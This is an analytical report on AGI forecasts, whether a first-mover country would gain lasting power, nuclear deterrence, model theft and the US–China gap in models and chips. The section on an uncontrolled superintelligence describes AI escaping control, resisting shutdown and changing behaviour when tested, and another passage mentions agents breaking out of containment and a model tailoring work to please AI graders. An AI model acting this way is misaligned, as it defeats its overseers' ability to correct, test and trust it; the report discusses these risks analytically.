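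Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions and build a track record, are much earlier. In the second half of 2026, roughly 1,900 forecasters there put the first general AI system in November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The system must pass a hard version of the Turing test, in which judges converse with it and try to tell it from a person, and must have the robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car. On a separate question about "weakly general" AI, which has easier criteria, the forecast was September 2027.

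The heads of AI companies have mostly given the earliest dates. In an interview early in 2026 (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was 90% confident of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He expected AI to handle software engineering from end to end within one or two years. A year earlier, Anthropic had told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" sooner, in late 2026 or early 2027.

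| Who | When asked | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in all non-physical occupations | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
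| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | One system passes set tests, including a robotic one | Median November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |

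### What is left once definitions match

Several of these disagreements are only apparent. The researchers who said 2047 and those who said 2116 came from the same population and were predicting the date of nearly the same event. On Metaculus, the forecast date for the stronger definition is three years later than for the weaker one.

The difference between what AI can do and what it has replaced causes similar confusion. Amodei complained to Patel that people misread his forecast that AI would write 90% of code as meaning companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He described separate milestones: AI writes 90% of the lines, then all of them, then does 90% of an engineer's whole job, including setting up systems, testing and writing memos, and then all of today's job. Even then, engineers may move on to managing AI, and demand for them would fall by 90% only later. Two people who agree about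 everything AI will do in 2028 could therefore give dates for "automating software engineering" that are years apart.

Groups that exclude physical work from their definition of AGI do not consistently give earlier dates, even though the exclusion should make AGI easier to reach. The expert panel excluded it and gave 2050, while the Metaculus question requires a robot and has a forecast of 2030. One reason is that passing a fixed set of tests is easier than outperforming strong professionals in every office job. But this cannot explain why the panel and the AI Futures Project differ so much, since both ask for AI that is better than very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The panel adds conditions on cost and commercial availability, which might account for a few years. The remaining gap of about two decades reflects disagreement about how AI will develop, rather than about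 how to define AGI.

In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), FutureSearch tried to remove differences in definition by collecting fifteen forecasts that use roughly the same one: most purely cognitive work can be automated better, faster and more cheaply than humans can do it. FutureSearch admits that some of the fifteen fit this definition only loosely, and the forecasts' medians still differed by many years.

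The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether AI will speed up AI research, so that the last abilities arrive quickly, and whether skills learnt on problems with checkable answers will carry over to other work. Forecasters with early dates expect both. Amodei is almost certain that the skills will carry over, but treats this as the main source of doubt on long timescales. The examples he gave Patel of hard-to-check tasks were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel.

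The later dates matter less to the race argument than they seem to, because a country could gain a large lead from AI that automates research and weapons design long before AI can do every office job.

### The case that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, that no forecast is needed because AGI already exists. They start from the assumption that humans have general intelligence. Since nobody is an expert in everything and human abilities vary widely, they argue that it is unfair to demand perfection or mastery of every field from a machine. They add that a machine doesn't need to surpass people, since that would be superintelligence.

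Chen and colleagues assess the evidence as one would for a person, using three tiers described in a university account by Erika Johnson. A system at the lowest tier can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the expert tier it wins olympiad gold medals, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people achieve. In February 2026 they judged that leading models met the lower two tiers and that this was enough to count as general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" such systems are generally intelligent. An older essay, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compared language models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was already general-purpose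 although later computers were far faster and more reliable.

The argument is stronger now than in February. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the kind of breakthrough the top tier requires, at least in mathematics. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the same ten days in November also brought proofs separating major classes in algebraic complexity theory and many results in combinatorics, some from a 16-year-old running an AI system on her laptop.

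*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. The objection is a good one, because forecasters use AGI to mean something more specific than broad competence. The expert panel's AGI has to outperform strong professionals across whole occupations, and no model does that. So Chen and colleagues can be right about general intelligence while the panel is right that its own milestone is still ahead. But if Chen and colleagues' definition of AGI is correct, the first country to build it has already done so and has not obviously gained lasting power from it, so the race argument requires a stricter definition.

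### The abilities sceptics say are missing

Sceptics usually name something that people do easily and models do badly, but several of their examples are out of date. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even conservative computer scientists would have said they would pay attention when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem or agents broke out of containment. Both have now happened, and Aaronson, a computer scientist, complains of a "shell game" in which doubters replace each milestone with a new one. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the November proof greatly surprised sceptics such as Gary Marcus, and many others. Replacing a milestone is sometimes justified, since a machine may reach it without the ability it was meant to indicate, but a sceptic's current examples still need to be checked against current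 models.

#### Learning on the job

A new employee learns the software, the customers and the unwritten rules within months. Patel raised with Amodei an objection he attributed to Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning: if models could learn as people do, companies would not have to build training exercises to teach them Excel or a web browser. Amodei replied that the exercises are meant to build general skill, as training on a great variety of text did earlier. He conceded that models need far more data than people, but said that once trained, they learn well from the material they can process at once, which can be a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

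ARC-AGI-3, a test designed to measure this kind of learning, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since become the first model to score 100%. On the 25 public games it needed 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline. The claim that models cannot learn a new task quickly is therefore out of date. But the games are short and their rules do not change, so the result is less relevant to whether a model can remember in June what a colleague explained in January, and that part of the objection still stands.

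#### Judgement about research

The evidence here points in both directions, and the difference seems to lie in what kind of judgement a test requires.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good safety research proposals from worse ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and largely agreed. The best model, Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

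Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion by fixing the problem in advance. A model receives one of eight open-ended problems in AI research, chooses an experiment, and uses the result to decide what to try next. A separate AI agent writes all the code, so that coding skill does not affect the score. Sherburn then compares how much computing a model and a human expert need to reach the same result. Measured against the best attempt from two or more experts on each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. This efficiency advantage has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The acceleration does not appear in models' final scores, for which the doubling time stayed at 14.6 months throughout.

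A model in TasteVal gets feedback within hours on whether its idea worked, while a model in TASTE gets none and has to predict what experts will value. Work in other fields fits this division. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a paper by the political scientist James Snyder, without being told which was which. GPT-4's research designs won 9% of the time. Since January 2026 almost every leading model has beaten Snyder on design, but graders mostly found the models' questions less valuable than his.

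A weakness of these tests is that they treat people's opinions as the correct answer. In the political science study, the human graders disagreed about which questions were good, so there was no clear standard to meet. *IdeaTaste* (2026) scored more than 90,000 AI-written proposals by how closely they matched what researchers went on to publish in 2026. Models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. A proposal better than anything people thought of would also have scored badly.

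Similarly, models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did in METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for doubting bold claims about AI, was not surprised and called for much more work on open-ended tasks. In practice, people still make the high-level choices. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) observes that AI can increasingly take over research that has a numerical score to improve, but that researchers have to decide which scores are worth improving. Even Alpöge's model needed what Häggström calls "judicious and patient prompting".

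This judgement is the missing ability that matters most for the dates, because it determines how much people will continue to limit the pace of AI research. But a company whose problems are already well defined may not need much of it to progress very fast.

#### Reliability

Late-2026 models can do very difficult tasks but still fail at ordinary ones. GPT-6.2 Astra was among the six models that fell short of Hong's employee standard at Epoch AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. It is also good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user needed. 凤凰网 reports that a seven-day test run made no progress and that OpenAI's own engineers have switched to another version.

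Small error rates matter because jobs consist of many steps. A worker who gets each step right 95% of the time completes twenty steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they tend to notice and repair them. Of the sceptics' objections about cognitive work, unreliability has the most support from everyday use. But a single better-trained release might reduce the error rate a great deal, so this objection does not justify a date decades away by itself.

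#### Physical skill

The researchers polled in 2023 expected AI to take 17 years to become able to install the electrical wiring in a new home. AI's performance at proofs, games and code is not evidence either way about its manual skill. But most definitions of AGI, including this report's, cover only cognitive tasks, so clumsy robots would delay the full automation of labour but not AGI.

### What company leaders gain, and how they have done

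Predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps a company that has to raise enormous sums. It gives investors a reason to buy now, attracts staff who want to be there when it happens, and makes governments listen. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's annual revenue grew about tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025, reaching $9–10 billion. The company has since sold shares to the public. Patel also asked why Anthropic was not buying more computing capacity if AGI was so close. The question matters because a company's spending is a better guide to its beliefs than its chief executive's interviews.

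AI company leaders also know things that outsiders do not, because they see models months before release. An unreleased model proved the Riemann hypothesis. A financial motive cannot explain all the early dates, since the AI Futures Project sells no AI models and is urging companies to pause.

Their record is mixed. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September. It counted one as correct, the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Three of the four failures came from company leaders. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman had said that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei had made the forecast about 90% of code. Five predictions are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, and the site deliberately picks the most prominent ones.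 Todd's larger comparison is better evidence, and it found company leaders only slightly too optimistic.

Amodei disputes one of these verdicts. He told Patel that AI did come to write 90% of the code at Anthropic and some other places on schedule. Anthropic later gave a figure of more than 80% by May 2026, which fits poorly with his claim.

#### "Late 2026 or early 2027"

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is more useful than most because it can soon be checked. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in late 2025, proposes a test. Powerful AI should be able to automate AI research almost completely, do the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and do the great majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI clearly can do none of this by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. The author gave it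 about a 6% chance of coming true.

To allow an earlier check, the author worked out what should happen each month if Anthropic were right. By June 2026, AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast and usually succeed at two-week tasks inside the company. By September, engineers would be five times as fast, and AI would complete most tasks that take an engineer many months. By December, AI would have automated research engineering, and the rest of AI research would follow in February 2027.

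Progress has been slower than that schedule. Anthropic's staff did report a fourfold gain in output in March, though the company thought that figure was too high. But the task lengths that Naam reports from inside OpenAI and Google are a small fraction of what benchmarks suggest, which is hard to reconcile with AI completing months of work unaided. In one of the simpler extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues, AI becomes able to replace a company's human researchers in July or September 2027, just after the deadline, and Anthropic's description also covers most other disciplines.

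The forecast is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, though it has not failed yet and its mathematical part has arguably come true. Redwood Research's sceptical case has also weakened in one respect. It relied mainly on METR's trend, which projected a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview had reached both by May. Even if the forecast is off by a year, it would still be far closer than the expert panel's date of 2050.

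### Out during 2025, in during 2026

Forecasters have changed their dates repeatedly, and largely together. Most of those FutureSearch tracked moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. But during 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier again, which FutureSearch attributes to rapid progress at Anthropic.

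Metaculus has the longest continuous record of forecasts. In 2020, its median date for general AI was 2060. According to *AGI Timelines* (2026), the median stayed at 2032 or 2033 for most of 2025 and moved to 2031 in February 2026. It has since moved to late 2030. The forecast for weakly general AI, a lower milestone, has moved later instead. In 2023, The Decoder reported that Metaculus expected it in January 2026, but it did not arrive by then, and the date is now September 2027.

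The expert panel's forecasts have changed more slowly. The panel's organisers compared 264 members' answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026 on a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of members stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

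Repeated revisions in the same direction are a warning sign, because someone who expects to move a forecast earlier after next year's news already has a reason to move it now. FutureSearch's author admitted to feeling that way in April, before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic.

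## Whether reaching AGI first would give a country lasting power

A country could build AGI first and gain only a head start, as Britain did with railways. The argument for racing depends on the first country gaining a decisive advantage, so its supporters have to explain why a lead of a few months would grow instead of disappearing.

### From months to dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known explanation of how being first could bring lasting power in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He considered how the first project to build a superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he described as one "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". His explanation depends on the crossover, the point after which an AI system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. KatjaGrace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence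 7*, an online discussion of the book, that most improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, so rivals should be improving about as fast. After the crossover, progress depends mainly on how good the leading system already is, so a small lead can grow.

How much a lead grows depends on how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, from the same series of discussions, Bostrom considered a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a slow one lasting decades or centuries. A project a few months ahead would finish a fast takeoff before anyone else had begun. In a slow one, rivals would have plenty of time to copy the leader. Bostrom thought the leader might win "even if the takeoff is not fast", because growth after the crossover would probably be exponential.

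The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the 2014 discussion that a billion-dollar project could become 10,000 times more productive and still account for only a modest share of world output. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless change was very rapid. His argument is less reassuring when the leader is a country, since the United States already produces about a quarter of world output.

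Leopold Aschenbrenner turned Bostrom's argument into one about countries. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he estimated that a company able to automate AI research could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading lab. The automated researchers would need no robots or laboratories, because AI research happens on computers. He expected them to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. The efficiency of algorithms was roughly tripling each year, so ten years of progress would multiply it by 100,000.

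Aschenbrenner assumed that a million times more research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, because a shortage of chips for experiments would limit the gain. He also reported a friend's objection that tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning and add little to the frontier labs' progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* makes a case similar to Aschenbrenner's, stressing that better software runs on existing chips and does not have to wait for new factories.

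The lead in AI then has to become a lead in weapons. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won a ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. In Situational Awareness he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly. In his account, the leader would have superhuman hacking, swarms of drones and robot factories, and its economy might grow by tens of per cent a year.

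### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it automates its AI research. The table shows how its lead changes, measured in years of research at the original pace.

| What happens next | At the start | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side speeds up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each side works five times faster once it automates research | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
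| Only the leader works five times faster | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

When both sides speed up, the rival stays six months behind, but each side now makes as much progress in six months as used to take two and a half years. The lead in progress equals the delay multiplied by the speed of research. If research keeps accelerating, the lead keeps growing even though both sides have automated, because the leader is always working faster.

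By this arithmetic, a tenfold speed-up and a two-year delay would produce a gap of 20 years, like the one in the Gulf War. With a six-month delay, research would have to run 40 times faster to produce the same gap. The AI Futures Project estimates that the current speed-up at Anthropic is 1.7, which would make a six-month delay equivalent to about ten months of progress. These figures also assume that weapons improve as quickly as AI research does, which is generous to Aschenbrenner's argument.

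The argument therefore depends mostly on how fast research becomes and how long the rival takes to get the same speed-up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, explores this with a model of two competing economies. In the model, λ is the rate at which a technology gap grows or shrinks if nothing else affects it. If λ is −0.25, imitation halves the gap in under three years, but if λ is +0.5, the gap reinforces itself and doubles about every 17 months.

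Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, and in about half of them the leader's income ended up at least 100 times the rival's. λ was positive in 96% of those runs. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.3 to +0.5, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive value. Nearly four in five of these reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the rest. The overall share of one half therefore depends on the range Sytsma chose and is not a forecast. No past technology is a precedent for the positive values, and Sytsma derived the highest one partly by assuming that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would remain after imitation.

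A few leads became overwhelming without self-accelerating research, usually because the leader invested its extra income in more hardware. In Sytsma's simulations, strong countermeasures that began once the leader was five times richer prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of these cases, but in only 12% of cases with self-accelerating research.

Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that gradual progress could also end in dominance. Kokotajlo later called one of the key arguments "importantly flawed" in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* and offered an improved version.

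### Nuclear weapons

The Gulf War is a poor guide to a conflict between the United States and China because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrents too. He says better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile.

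The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in Perry World House's 2025 collection, published with RAND. He argues that a nuclear state can protect its forces with measures much simpler than the weapons needed to destroy them. It can build decoys, keep bombers in the air, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose launch plans at random. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, it could put them in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Against a perfect missile shield, it could smuggle weapons in or send them by sea. Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence.

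The attacker also has to succeed almost completely on the first attempt. A strike that destroyed 99% of 500 warheads would leave five, enough to destroy several cities. Fearon adds that nobody can test such an attack realistically, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success.

Fearon uses North Korea to show what this means for power. It has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, and the United States has not been able to make it give them up. The American economy is already far more than 100 times the size of North Korea's. If a gap that large has given the United States so little control over North Korea, there is little reason to expect that growth from AGI would let one nuclear power dictate to another. Sytsma likewise distinguishes economic dominance from the power to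 coerce.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that people can judge this question at all. They compare humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies to such arguments that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, racing makes no sense, because people could not trust even their own government with it.

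Fearon makes a strong case against the claim that AGI would let a country dominate another well-armed nuclear power, but his case depends on timing. He accepts that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed if the other side's forces stay as they are today. Most of the countermeasures he describes need no advanced AI, so a country can start on them before its rival has AGI, and it may be too late if it waits until the new weapons appear.

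Smaller victories are also possible despite deterrence. Fearon concedes that if only one side could disable the other's military networks while protecting its own, its conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least for a while. Better targeting could help China in the opening stage of an attack on Taiwan. A large American or Chinese lead could matter much more to countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally.

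Lawfare describes the resulting dilemma for advocates of the race. If nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner will not rule the world. If AGI undermines deterrence, it creates a grave danger whoever wins, including the risk of a preventive attack on the leader.

### Theft, copying and published models

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union, helped by spies in the Manhattan Project, tested its own in 1949. In the 2014 discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities before then. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The monopoly alone did not bring lasting power, because the United States would have had to use it to stop the Soviet programme and chose not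 to.

A trained AI model is easier to steal than a bomb factory because it is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with enough chips can run. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could steal the weights of an automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion, and that it might even reach superintelligence first if it were less cautious. He presents this as a reason for much tighter security, but it also means that a single theft could erase a lead built over several years.

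Rivals can often learn from a model without hacking its developer. If the developer publishes the weights, rivals can use the model directly, and if it only sells access, they can train their own models on the answers. A leader can prevent this by keeping its best model secret, but then it earns no money from the model and few people outside the company benefit from it. Its own staff can still use the model for research.

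A country that stole the leader's model weights would still need chips to run them. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it could run about a tenth as many automated researchers, and it might fall behind again after copying the model. The possibility of copying is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a lead based on algorithms would last, but a weaker reason to doubt one based on compute. This makes the size of the chip gap between the United States and China very important.

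### Spreading AI through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote the 2018 essay against the arms-race framing, raises a different objection in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that a general-purpose technology such as electricity changes the balance of power when it spreads through a whole economy, and that the country that spreads it best may not be the one that invented it. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States gained more from using new machine tools across many industries because it had trained many ordinary engineers who could use them. In the 1980s Japan seemed likely to overtake the United States through its success in electronics, but American businesses made wider use of computers and the United States stayed ahead.

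On this view, a few months' lead in the best model matters less than the years it takes to train workers and reorganise companies. Fearon similarly argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, production methods, training and thousands of small decisions. He suspects that the greatest military benefit would go to the country that used AGI to improve its whole defence industry, a task that depends as much on government and society as on the AI.

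The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the path of earlier general technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint work, Narayanan says its transformative effects will unfold "over decades". The usual comparison is the electric motor. Factories took decades to benefit fully from it because their owners first had to rearrange buildings and ways of working designed around steam. Narayanan advises governments to make society more resilient and help AI spread, which is a very different policy from racing to AGI.

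Figures on adoption support both sides. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. Two months later, a survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it. Both figures are more than a year old, and comparing them overstates the American lead because the Chinese percentage includes children and the elderly. Hundreds of millions of people had started using generative AI within three years of ChatGPT's release, so it spread much faster than the electric motor did. But Americans were using it for only about 6% of their working hours, so most work had yet to change.

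Defenders of the decisive advantage have two good answers. One is that AI does not need to spread widely to be dangerous to a rival. An AI company can automate its own research without persuading any hospital or bank to change, and the military may need only a few new weapons. The other is that competition can speed up adoption. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes how both governments in the *AI 2027* scenario create special economic zones with fewer rules to slow the use of AI. Decades may also be too long an estimate for adoption, since smartphones went from 10% to 50% adoption in about four years, according to Sytsma.

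These answers work best for software. An AI company can use a better algorithm the day it is found, and a cyberattack needs no factory. Special zones can remove the need for permits, but people or robots still have to build the factories, make the drones and learn to use them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI that can replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Even at that speed, ten years of ordinary development and production would take one year, so the rival in the example above, six months behind, would be working on its own versions before the leader's new weapons were ready.

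### A superintelligence that nobody controls

All of these arguments assume that the country that builds a superintelligence can use it. Rendall and colleagues argue that if the AI escapes human control, it gains the decisive advantage instead of any country. Such an AI could harm people without hating them, by pursuing a goal its designers never intended and taking resources that humans need. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since being off would stop it from achieving almost any goal. Sytsma's model leaves out loss of control by assuming that developers can deploy AGI reliably.

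Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as uncertain. They cite a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They also note that 40 per cent of the researchers surveyed that year saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

This objection is most serious for versions of the race argument in which AGI brings the most power. An AI able to find every Chinese submarine, break into military networks and outwit an entire government would probably also be able to defeat its own operators if it had reason to. A weaker AI would be easier to control but less likely to overcome a nuclear-armed rival. Advocates can reply that control depends on an AI's goals as well as its abilities, and that a lead would give the country time to get those goals right. The country would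 still need reliable evidence of the system's goals before giving it that much power, and Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners might not benefit the country that built it. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with a perfectly loyal robot army could rule forever, without fear of a coup or popular revolt. Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home in the same way. Most Americans could then lose power even if the United States won the race.

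## How far China trails the United States in models and chips

In early December 2026 the best Chinese model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best American model on the market. China is much further behind in chips. One of its largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. China can close a gap in models with a single good release, but closing a gap in chips takes years.

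### Months behind on tests

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the three-month figure from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose scores can be compared over time. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) with 337. Ninety-three days earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 had become the first proprietary model on the market to score at least 337.

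Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, is 177 days behind, so China leads among open models by about three months. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* puts Tencent's Hy4 alongside Kimi at the top of the open-weight ranking, followed by models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. All four companies are Chinese, so China's position does not depend on one lab.

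Raschka's comparison leaves out Alibaba's Qwen4-Max because Alibaba did not release the weights when it launched the model in mid-November. Alibaba claims that Qwen4-Max rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). Developers' own comparisons tend to be flattering. In the results Moonshot published for Kimi K3 in July, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis ranked it below Sol (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026).

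Other analysts get longer lags with other tests. Epoch AI used its capabilities index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of it for cybersecurity alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's time horizons. *How far behind are open models?* split 17 benchmarks into nine with public questions and eight with private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. According to Digital Today, CAISI converted scores to months by matching the model with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier and did about as well on nine benchmarks in five areas.

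| What was compared | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| Best open-weight models, average for January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Open-weight models on METR's tasks, September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Open-weight models on public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) on cybersecurity | Barry | 6–7 months |
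| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| Open-weight models on private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmark results is a reason to be cautious about the shorter estimates of China's lag. A developer can train a model on public questions, either deliberately or because they have leaked into its training text, and the model's score then overstates its ability on other tasks.

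An average can also hide a large gap at one important task. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that Kimi K3 had eliminated a lead that American policymakers had put at six to twelve months. A week later, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control of the target with an average of 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 with none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, although it finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers ran few tests, and the network had no active defenders.

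### Chips and data centres

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates how much power the computers at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia could draw, based on how much heat the rooftop cooling units seen in satellite photographs could remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and moving fans and water vapour suggested that three were running. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate that the racks held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

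Analysts compare such sites in H100-equivalents. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, explains that they divide a chip's peak operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100. A 910C counts as 0.76, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 count as about 2.5 each. Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as many. The uncertainty about Horinger alone means it could have anywhere from 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's computing power. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

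According to Epoch AI, a Google site became the world's largest in August 2024 with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached that size two years later. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will have 141,000 in early 2028. The largest American site passed that size between September 2024 and February 2025, which would put Horinger about three years behind.

The size of a single site limits how large a model a company can conveniently train there, but a country's total compute is a better guide to how many experiments it can run. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in total AI compute at about nine to one, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, or three fifths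 of Colossus 2's capacity.

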